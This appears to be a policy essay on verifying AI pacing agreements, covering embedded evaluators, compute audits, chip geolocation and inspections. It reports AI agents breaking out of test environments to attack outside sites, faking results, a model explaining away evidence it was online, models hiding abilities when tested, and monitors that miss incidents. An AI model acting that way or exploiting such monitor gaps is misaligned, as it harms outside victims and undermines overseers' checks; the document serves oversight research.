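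Even a developer that finds and promptly reports a failure may explain it incorrectly. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of Claude's alignment. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic concluded that Claude had tended to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet, and that Anthropic shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the model believed. Anthropic also tested new monitors on the incidents. One type caught them reliably, but another would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most.

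### Disclosure without a treaty

People who think publicity and reputation can substitute for verification will see support for their view in the same events. No treaty obliged any of these companies to search its records. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began a search of 141,006 test runs. It found three incidents within a day or so and published them within a week. The Straits Times reports that Meta also searched and found a previously unknown breach of its own.

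Some of what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed would probably never have come out otherwise. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of misaligned model activity that it started after the Hugging Face breach. It then told the Australian government, whose own systems had missed the break-in. A company that cared only about appearances could have kept quiet. Wijk and colleagues also credit OpenAI with being very forthcoming, and with inviting them back to give them more data when they pointed out gaps.

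This is real evidence that companies will disclose embarrassing failures voluntarily. I don't think it stretches as far as pacing agreements, though, and the wiki

 episode is one reason for doubt. On September 4, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports. Fortune (2026) adds that the agents' activity had stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down. If that is right, the company knew and kept it to itself until the press had the story. OpenAI's answer was that the industry had no clear standard yet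 for reporting such behavior, which is true, and which is also an argument for having one.

The series of voluntary searches in July also began with a victim, Hugging Face, which had already published its notice and was investigating when OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI might have come forward anyway, but it had little chance of keeping the matter secret. A company that secretly exceeds a compute cap doesn't break into anyone's systems, so there is no victim to raise the alarm.

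The incentives to disclose also differ. A developer that admits to a security failure can look candid, and its rivals gain little from the news. Admitting to a broken pacing agreement would give those rivals grounds to drop their own limits. Whatever prompted Anthropic's search in July, it came months after the first failure. Searches prompted by publicity after something has gone badly wrong elsewhere are a poor substitute for scheduled checks.

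Preparing for an outside review can expose failures that an internal search misses. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. It found them in August only because it was assembling records to share with METR, and they contained the January incident. METR had not yet read any of the records. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

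A warning also has to reach the right person. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach by email to an address where the public can send security tips. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The breach was minor, and the portal held no patient records. But in a pacing agreement with a short response time, a nine-day delay inside the government that received the warning could matter as much as a slow inspector.

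### How far a few cases can be pushed

Two of the table's five rows concern the same company and the same faulty tests. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, cautioned after Anthropic's first disclosure that two announcements in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. More announcements have followed, and METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The longer list is still a selective sample, because it omits failures that nobody noticed and the many controls that worked.

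Anthropic's search comes closest to providing a rate. Its first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. An auditor who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The fault was easier to detect than this rate suggests, because the rate counts only the runs in which Claude did damage, not all those in which the connection was open. Testing the connection itself could have revealed the fault before the first run, and Anthropic lists such a test among the precautions that might have prevented the incidents.

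Developers had also adopted these safeguards for their own purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted their tests to stay isolated, since a breach would embarrass them and could expose them to lawsuits. They still didn't know that isolation had failed, which is a reason to doubt controls that a company accepts only because its rivals insist. But isolation is unusually hard to maintain. One open path is enough to defeat it, and in OpenAI's case capable agents were looking for one. A company is much more likely to know how many chips it owns, because it paid for them and has to supply them with power. It may be less sure how those chips were used, particularly if AI agents start and label many of the jobs. The failures of 2026 are therefore strong grounds for distrusting a company's declaration that its agents stayed within bounds, and weaker grounds for distrusting one about its total compute.

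## Ways of checking controls inside AI companies and data centres

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders study code, training records and unreleased models, but both kept the right to remove sensitive material before publication. Audited accounts of a company's compute were still only a proposal, and the equipment rival states would need to check each other's data centres was mostly still at the design stage. Companies can therefore already do a fair amount to prove claims to competitors, but governments trying to catch each other cheating can't yet do much beyond watching construction by satellite, tracking chip sales and hoping for leaks.

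| Method | Who observes what | What it can show about operation | What it gives away | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside researchers read code, logs and training data inside the company and talk to staff | Whether a particular safeguard worked while they were looking | Training methods, unreleased models | Pilots on agreed topics |
| Compute accounts | The company logs every job and an auditor checks the logs | How much of the declared compute went to each kind of work | Research priorities, volume of customer use | Detailed proposal |
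| Locating chips | An outside body times signed replies from chips | Where a chip is, but not what it is doing | Sites and numbers of chips | Simple in principle; needs secure keys inside the chips |
| Recording cluster traffic | Devices on the cables copy or fingerprint the data | That nobody rewrote the records afterward | Little, if the data stay on site | Design |
| Re-running declared work | Inspectors repeat a random sample on isolated machines | That a job did what the operator declared | Code and data, unless only a verdict leaves the room | Design |
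| Inspections and interviews | People visit sites and question staff | Whatever they happen to see or hear | Potentially a lot | Routine in arms control; in AI, only by invitation |

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's September proposal would give evaluators access to a company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, they could publish their findings independently, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. Altman also promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

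The main reason to place evaluators inside a company is that many failures happen long before a model is finished. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Safety also depends on things an evaluator cannot learn just by sending questions to a finished model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning.

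OpenAI had already tried a small version of the arrangement. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

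The two researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring. This is good evidence that embedded evaluators can check whether a control works, because OpenAI had installed the monitoring and was relying on it. But the researchers assessed the system as of July 21 or earlier. OpenAI says it has since repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

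On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describe the organizations' assignments.

| Assessor | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers |
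| METR | Dangerous or unexpected behavior that OpenAI's tests missed; separately, whether OpenAI's monitoring recognizes such behavior |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are adequate; in 2027, how OpenAI uses the results when it decides on a release |

Apollo's pilot is the best documented of these. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They can see relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions that Apollo and OpenAI have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold material for security, to protect intellectual property or because of technical difficulties, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavorable. OpenAI can also limit which supporting evidence Apollo publishes.

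Access to staff is narrower than "employee-like" suggests. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

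The list of approved employees would have mattered in the Hugging Face case, where some staff had seen the isolation fail weeks earlier. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5 of 200 relevant employees know about a failure, and the company approves 20 of the 200 without knowing who those 5 are. The evaluators would have about a 41% chance of being able to speak freely to at least one employee who knows. The chance would be lower if the company chose people it expected to be reassuring.

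OpenAI replies that the field has no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The point about standards is fair, since even the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise." OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees, so he has a grievance, but he also knows unusually well what access evaluators need.

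Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four appointments but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presents them as fulfilling the White House accord, which asked for much less. The terms improve on the summer pilot in one useful way, by letting Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers should at least be able to tell a clean result from one that covers only the parts OpenAI chose to show.

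For a pacing agreement, what evaluators are assigned to check matters more than how much access they have. None of the assignments, as described, covers how many chips OpenAI uses for capability research, when a training run began, or whether anyone used a new model for research during a waiting period. Evaluators could check these things without a new kind of institution. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify and report on publicly. A claim such as "We did not begin training our next model before January" would fit that format well.

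### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research is the best test so far of what an invited outsider can establish. METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and published its findings on November 5. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

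Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used in their estimate. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look faster by comparison.

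METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published earlier, because METR's access let it include newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. A competitor who judged Anthropic's pace by its products would not have known about them.

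METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is probably the most important finding for anyone who must rely on a company's published statements. Anthropic may not have been dishonest, but a rival reading the public version would have got the wrong impression. Outside review had already had some effect on these reports. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text to match its updated review.

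Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, the history of improvements in training efficiency, spending on AI agents, staff numbers and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews, which by agreement excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases as too sensitive.

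Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for the project. Relying on a company's own staff is sensible when the company is cooperative, since outsiders would take months to learn its records, but it would be a poor way to detect that a company had left a cluster out of the figures.

The interviews and surveys were much less informative than the records. In informal polls, employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the company by the same factor. An auditor with only interviews would have struggled to tell a twofold acceleration from a tenfold one.

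The redactions drew the most criticism. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the study at all, and he thinks Congress should want to see the full version.

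Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His second reason is hard to dismiss, because publishing ways to speed up research would defeat the purpose of an effort to slow the frontier. But it doesn't rule out showing the evidence privately to a second group of qualified readers, who could say whether they agree with METR.

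Suppose several companies had agreed to advance no more than 1.5 times as fast as in the earlier period. Anthropic would have broken the agreement if METR's best estimate of 2 is right, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values that would comply. Even the narrower interval from the index begins at 1.5, which is within the limit. Although METR had better access than any previous outsider, it could not have confidently declared a violation. Compliance with a limit on inputs would have been easier to judge, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

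The study also showed how an outsider can press a company on whether it has crossed its own thresholds. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands under the policy. Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed the threshold, but it will have to give reasons if it disagrees. McCandlish added that this project began well before Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and is separate from it.

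### Audits and statements with legal force

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and free use of their models, and any of them could stop inviting it back. A legal duty to undergo audits would remove that choice. Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 both deal with outside audits. As introduced in 2025, the California bill focused on auditors, who would have to enroll with a state agency before auditing AI systems. A public register would help a competitor that doubts an auditor's competence, but it wouldn't by itself give the auditor access to a data center, and no US state can compel a developer in China.

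Companies can also make a statement more credible by putting it in a document where falsehoods carry legal risk, such as a prospectus. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, filed in October before its shares began trading, that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. Even Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which complains that no outsider can check the delay, accepts that Anthropic did move something. The threat of an investor lawsuit gives a company's lawyers a reason to check the dates before the company publishes them, though a lawsuit isn't verification.

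### Accounting for compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Romeo Dean and Larsen, 2026) works out what a company would have to record to make a credible statement about its compute. The method would apply to caps like the AI Futures Project's proposed limit of 5% of compute for capability research.

The company first logs every job with the number of chip-hours it used, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the log also identifies the owner, the code and the datasets. For a customer's request, it records the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the company later trained on the exchange. It also includes the transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids this. The log links each research job to any jobs it started and to the AI agent that started it, if there was one, so that an auditor can trace a chain of experiments that agents launched without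 a human operator.

Next, the company converts its different chips into one unit, such as the equivalent of an Nvidia H100. The conversion ratio can change the result. In an invented example, a company has 100,000 older chips and 100,000 newer ones, and does all its capability research on 20,000 of the newer ones. If a newer chip counts as four older ones, research takes 80,000 of 500,000 units, or 16%. If it counts as two, research takes 40,000 of 300,000 units, or 13.3%. Newer chips can be much better at some kinds of work than at others, so no single ratio is right for everything, and the parties would have to agree on one in advance.

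The company then uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the same work also improves safety. Reviewers therefore don't have to ask what researchers intended, which was the hardest part of the earlier compute-cap example. But Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is still elusive.

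The company also estimates how many chips were idle because they were spares, out of service or not yet installed. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company without a pacing commitment, idle chips account for 7% of compute. That is more than the AI Futures Project would allow for all capability research, so an auditor would have to confirm that the idle chips really were idle.

In the rest of the example, 64% goes to capability research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to programs that screen for misuse, and 4% to other research. The remaining 2% also went to serving customers, but the company later trained on those exchanges, so this 2% counts toward capabilities and raises the capability share to 66%. Under pacing, the capability share falls to 20% and the share for serving customers rises to 51%. These figures are illustrative and were not measured at any company.

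Cutting capability research from 66% to 20% of a company's compute would reduce it by 70% at first, but it could still grow with the company's total compute. If that total doubled every six months, as Gan assumed in his model of a pause, research would return to its original level in about ten months. The parties could lower the permitted share over time or cap chip-hours instead.

Dean and Larsen suggest that the company publish its shares about every two weeks, together with its conversion ratios, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error. The short interval would make gaps easy to notice. Three days of missing logs would be more than a fifth of a two-week period, compared with about a thirtieth of a three-month period.

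Each disclosure would also describe about 30 projects that the company classified as something other than capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute actually went to capability research, there would be about a 96% chance that the sample included at least one misclassified project. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45%. Readers would still have to recognize the project from its description. Over several disclosures, even a small amount of misclassification would probably be discovered, unless the company wrote the descriptions to hide it.

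A third-party auditor would check all this against the underlying records. The company would publish the results at first in the safety framework that California's SB-53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or under a regulation with heavier penalties. Dean and Larsen expect the prospect of liability to make chief executives and boards check their own companies more carefully, which would be valuable given the honest errors of 2026.

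Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to exploit it, above all by using compute outside their own accounts or misclassifying capability work. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error within about 6% even under that pressure.

In their summary of that argument, they don't specify what the 6% is a percentage of. If it means six percentage points of the company's total compute, a company that reports 20% could be using 26%, nearly a third more research than it declared. Under a cap of 5%, the same error would allow 11%, more than twice the limit, so the method would be useful for a generous cap but nearly useless for a strict one. If it means 6% of the capability share, a reported 20% could be only 21.2%. Either way, the figure comes from an argument about what auditors could achieve,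 so it shouldn't be treated as a measured error rate.

### Checking between rival states

Rival states share no court that could punish an operator for destroying the logs, and an inspector would have to consider whether the host government had helped fake them. Proposals for states therefore rely more on equipment and on combinations of methods.

Most ways of checking these controls begin with compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short advisory brief, explains that compute is measurable and concentrated in a few companies, and that states could verify its amount and allocation now or in the near future. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Harack and colleagues divide the task into confirming that the work a state declares follows the rules and confirming that there is no large undeclared work.

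Harack and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent approaches to verification. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. If each approach had an even chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, a cheater would escape all six about once in 64 attempts. In practice, a government that can frighten whistleblowers can probably also tamper with the devices in its own data centres, so the real chance of escape would be higher. As of 2025, many of the devices also still had to be built and tested against skilled attackers.

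In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart rely less on new hardware. They accept that many ideal tools aren't feasible yet, but argue that more access can often replace them. For example, a government that can't get a cryptographic proof of what a data centre is doing could send inspectors. This makes verification possible sooner, but reveals more to the inspectors.

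#### Locating chips

A chip with a secret key can sign a message that no other chip could have signed. To check the chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow the area.

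Remote location checks can show that a chip sold to one country hasn't moved to another. They don't show what the chip is computing, and they fail if someone extracts the key the chip uses to identify itself. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled away or may have broken. Large data centers regularly replace failed chips, so the parties would need a procedure for retiring them, perhaps by returning them or destroying them in front of an inspector.

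#### Recording traffic and re-running work

A special processor installed in a cluster could monitor it, but the United States and China would struggle to find one they both trust. China would suspect a processor designed in the United States, and the United States would suspect one that had spent months in a Chinese data center. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outlines a design that doesn't need a shared processor. It starts with taps on the network cables, which capture the data passing between machines while a job is running.

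Next, a small device turns the captured data into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data. Once the inspectors have the hashes, the operator can't change the records undetected, even though the inspectors haven't yet seen any of the data. The inspectors later pick some intervals to examine, and the operator supplies the code and data for those intervals. Separate machines with no outside connection repeat the work, compare the results, and have to release only the outcome of that comparison.

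MIRI's design keeps the devices that make fingerprints and control what gets out as simple as possible, since a simple device gives an attacker less to exploit. The fast machines that repeat the work don't have to be as simple. The design also uses seals and signing keys, but never as the only defense. Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the isolated room if they become practical for jobs of this size.

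Inspectors wouldn't have to repeat much of the declared work. If they choose pieces at random and can always recognize a false one, the number they must repeat for a 95% chance of catching at least one false piece depends on what share of the declared work is false.

| Share of declared work that is false | Pieces to re-run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a quarter's work divides into a million equal pieces, rerunning 2,995 of them takes about 0.3% of the original compute. Storage may be the larger expense, because the operator has to be able to produce any piece the inspectors might pick. Even without cheating, two runs of the same job can differ slightly because of rounding on AI chips, so the parties would have to agree on how much difference to accept.

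A successful re-run shows that the declared code and data produced the recorded output, but not why anyone wanted that output. This gap matters for checking a limit on capability research, but hardly at all for a cap on the size of training runs.

#### Inspections and interviews

Inspectors on site can count racks, compare serial numbers with a declaration, follow cables and check that the taps are in the right places. They can also ask an engineer what a job was for, which no device can do. States have decades of practice with such inspections, but the interviews at Anthropic and OpenAI show how much depends on the terms. A state would probably insist on choosing who speaks to foreign inspectors, as OpenAI did with Apollo, and the people interviewed would have far more to fear from saying the wrong thing.

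Inspections work better when inspectors can test fingerprinted records. An inspector who arrives on day 80 can then ask about day 12, and the operator can't alter the records from that day unnoticed.

### Valid tests and hidden sites

Perfect records could prove that a company ran the agreed test on a particular model before releasing it and that the model scored 2% on dangerous tasks, but not that the model was safe. The model may have recognized the test and behaved better than it would in use, a problem that Apollo calls evaluation awareness. The test may also have left out the tasks on which the model was dangerous.

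Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models that don't realize they are being tested. If all 20 are unaware of the test, 2 of them pass. If half of them recognize it and hide their abilities, 11 pass. The logs would be equally complete in both cases, and re-running the test would give the same score, so neither check would reveal the hidden abilities. Transluce's work on OpenAI's safety tests and METR's search for behavior that those tests missed address this problem directly, but they depend on researchers finding the flaws, and no record can prove that they found them all.

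Inspectors have no logs to examine from undeclared sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that several methods together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep an operation secret by spreading it over many locations. One method is inspecting sites at random or on suspicion, since evidence at one location may lead to the others. The argument is plausible for large operations, which need many people and a lot of chips and electricity. However, MIRI wants an international halt to frontier development, so it has a stake in showing that a halt would be enforceable.

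A search that finds nothing should make a government more confident that its rival has no hidden site, but how much more depends on how good the search is. Suppose the government initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden site. If its search would find such a site 80% of the time and finds nothing, that chance falls to about 2%. If the search would succeed only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. These success rates are guesses, but two governments could get a better estimate by running an exercise in which one hides a small cluster on its territory and the other tries to find it.

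## How much verification is enough

Two governments that ran such an exercise might learn that a search that finds nothing still leaves a 2% chance of a hidden site, or an 8% chance. Whether that is low enough for them to stop training is a political choice. People who disagree about whether coordination needs verification disagree least about how much is enough. Few of those who call it a precondition ask for certainty, and those who would accept little verification still want some evidence. Many critics object mainly that the checks rivals could tolerate would be weaker than the checks they need. US officials argued for decades about how much verification to require.

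### From "adequate" to "effective"

Richard Nixon told his SALT negotiators that an agreement had to be "adequately verifiable." *The politics of verification*, written in the mid-1980s at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces what the phrase came to mean. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, verification was adequate if US intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk in time for the United States to respond effectively, even if smaller violations went unnoticed. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, said this put the Soviet Union in a "double bind," because cheating small enough to hide would gain too little to be worth the political risk, and the United States would detect anything larger in time to respond.

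A senator asked Brown how his wife would feel if he told her he had been "adequately faithful." Brown answered that it would depend on the alternative. In arms control, the alternative to an imperfectly verified treaty was usually no treaty.

The Reagan administration changed the word to "effective" and said it also wanted fewer ambiguous situations. SIPRI thought the new word was mostly symbolic, and later usage supports that. People usually credit the best-known test of effective verification to Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control. Under this test, the United States should be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes nearly the same test. Nitze's test is the 1970s standard with a clearer account of what the response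 has to achieve.

People who agree on the test can still disagree about whether a treaty meets it. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) described the purpose of verification in much the same terms and defended the treaty's provisions. Bryan Smith, who had analyzed the treaty for the Senate Intelligence Committee, found them badly inadequate in *Verification After the New START Treaty* (2020). He objected that ten warhead inspections a year covered only 2–3% of Russia's force, so they could never show that the total was under the limit of 1,550.

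A sample can limit how much cheating is plausible. Suppose inspectors checked 100 missiles at random over several years and every count matched. If more than 3% of the missiles had carried extra warheads throughout, the inspectors would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one.

Smith's other objection is harder to answer. The original START treaty counted the warheads each missile could carry, based on flight tests, while New START counted only the warheads actually on it. Russia could therefore comply fully while keeping spare warheads in storage to load in a crisis. Smith cites an estimate that loading them would have increased the number of warheads on Russia's missiles by a third.

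A cap on how companies use their chips has the same weakness. A company that devotes 5% of its chips to capability research runs the other 95% in the same data centers and could reassign many of them within days. Perfect evidence of past compliance wouldn't prevent that. A limit on how many chips a company owns would be harder to break suddenly, but it would also restrict how many customers the company could serve.

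### What would count as significant for AI

Even nuclear experts struggled to say which violations mattered. Under one proposal to end the production of nuclear explosives, verification would be adequate if it could detect secret production equal to a tenth of the US stockpile over ten years. Adding 1% a year would hardly upset the balance between two huge arsenals. But SIPRI points out that it would also be enough for at least 1,000 weapons a year, and Brown warned that a president who called that adequate would probably end up on the front page of *The New York Times*.

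In a pacing agreement, a violation is significant if it gives the cheater a lead that the others can't make up after they find out. Suppose the cap on capability research is 5% of compute and a company secretly uses 15% for three months. If progress were proportional to compute, the company would make as much progress in those three months as the agreed pace allows in nine, gaining six months on its rivals. If tripling the compute multiplied the pace by only about 1.7, it would gain about two months. Neither gain would matter much to a rival two years ahead, but either could put the cheater ahead of a rival with a lead of a few weeks.

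The parties would have to turn this into something an auditor can measure, such as a number of undeclared chip-hours. Mark Daley, in War on the Rocks, lists other choices they would face, including how quickly they must detect an undeclared run and how to add up a run spread over several companies. He expects politics to influence the answers, as it did in the debates over a nuclear test ban. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work, and both had some scientific support.

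For a safeguard such as isolating tests, the significance of a violation depends on the harm to outsiders rather than the cheater's gain. OpenAI gained no lead when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but any sensible standard would treat that failure as significant because it harmed outsiders. An agreement that covers both pacing and safeguards therefore needs two definitions of significance.

Wan and colleagues suggest that AI regulation is most feasible with relatively light checks, such as reporting requirements, and that deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to arrange. They may be right about what governments will accept, but a check that everyone accepts can still miss the violations that matter.

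### How much an alarm proves

Suppose 10% of parties cheat, and a check catches 90% of cheaters but wrongly flags 5% of parties that comply. Out of 1,000 parties, the check flags 90 of the 100 that cheat and 45 of the 900 that comply. If the others punished all 135 flagged parties, one in three of those they punished would be innocent.

False alarms also accumulate. Six compliant developers checked every quarter go through 24 checks a year. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, they can expect 1.2 false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one is 71% (1 − 0.95²⁴). An agreement that ended at the first alarm would probably not last a year, even if every developer complied.

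Some officials have nevertheless wanted to treat every discrepancy as a violation. As a stopgap for New START, Smith proposed counting any mismatch between a declaration and an inspection, or even an unavoidable delay, as a breach of the warhead limit. SIPRI calls a milder version of this view "legalistic." Its supporters reasonably worry that ignoring small violations invites larger ones, but the closer monitoring they need also produces more false alarms.

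The solution is a second-stage inquiry before any penalty. Suppose the inquiry is as accurate as the first check and its errors are unrelated to the first check's errors. The table shows how likely a flagged party is to be guilty, depending on how common cheating is.

| Share of parties that cheat | Guilty, if the first check flags it | Guilty, if the inquiry also finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
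| 2% | 27% | 87% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% | More than 99% |

The rows can also represent observers with different opinions of the same company. After one alarm, an observer who started at 2% would think the company was probably innocent, while one who started at 50% would be almost sure it was guilty. After the inquiry, both would think it was probably guilty. This matters between hostile states, because people tend to interpret evidence according to their existing suspicions. SIPRI describes an experiment in which students supervised two workers who produced the same amount. The supervisors usually had less trust in the worker they had watched closely, apparently because that worker might have been working only because they were watching.

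With both stages, six compliant developers would face a wrongful finding about once every 17 years, but the process would catch 81% of cheaters instead of 90%. An 81% detection rate is still far above the rate needed to deter small violations in a long race, though it may be too low if a secret lead would be very valuable.

The inquiry helps much less if it repeats the mistakes of the first check. If a storage failure wiped the logs, a second team relying on the same logs would be misled too. The second team should use other evidence, such as power records, network recordings and interviews. The parties should probably also keep the first alarm confidential, since SIPRI warns that an accusation can do lasting damage even if the evidence later clears the accused.

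A skeptic can always say that the inquiry missed something. Smith doubts Russia's apparent compliance with New START partly because "we've never found anything successfully hidden." SIPRI had criticized the same claim some 35 years earlier. The claim is true by definition, so no inspection could count against it.

### How much a delay costs

Inquiries take time, which may be scarcer in AI than in arms control. One common measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's June essay put the doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, a developer that kept advancing for six months while everyone else paused would have a model that could handle tasks 2.8 times as long as before (2^(6/4)). The Institute for Progress uses an estimate of seven months for software engineering, which gives a factor of 1.8.

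The delay that matters runs from the start of the violation to the response. If a cheater starts the day after an audit, the next audit finds the problem, the inquiry takes 30 days and a decision takes another 14, the delay is roughly the time between audits plus 44 days.

| Time between audits | Longest delay before a response | Growth in task length if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
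|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 409 days | 10-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 90 days | 134 days | 2.1-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 14 days | 58 days | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |

An annual audit fails Nitze's test at either rate, at least for a pause. It can still establish whether the company's chip inventory is accurate and its logging works, since those change slowly, and it can support a fine after the fact. But someone has to monitor chip use much more often. With checks every two weeks, most of the delay comes from the inquiry and the decision, so agreeing on a faster procedure would shorten it more than hiring more auditors would.

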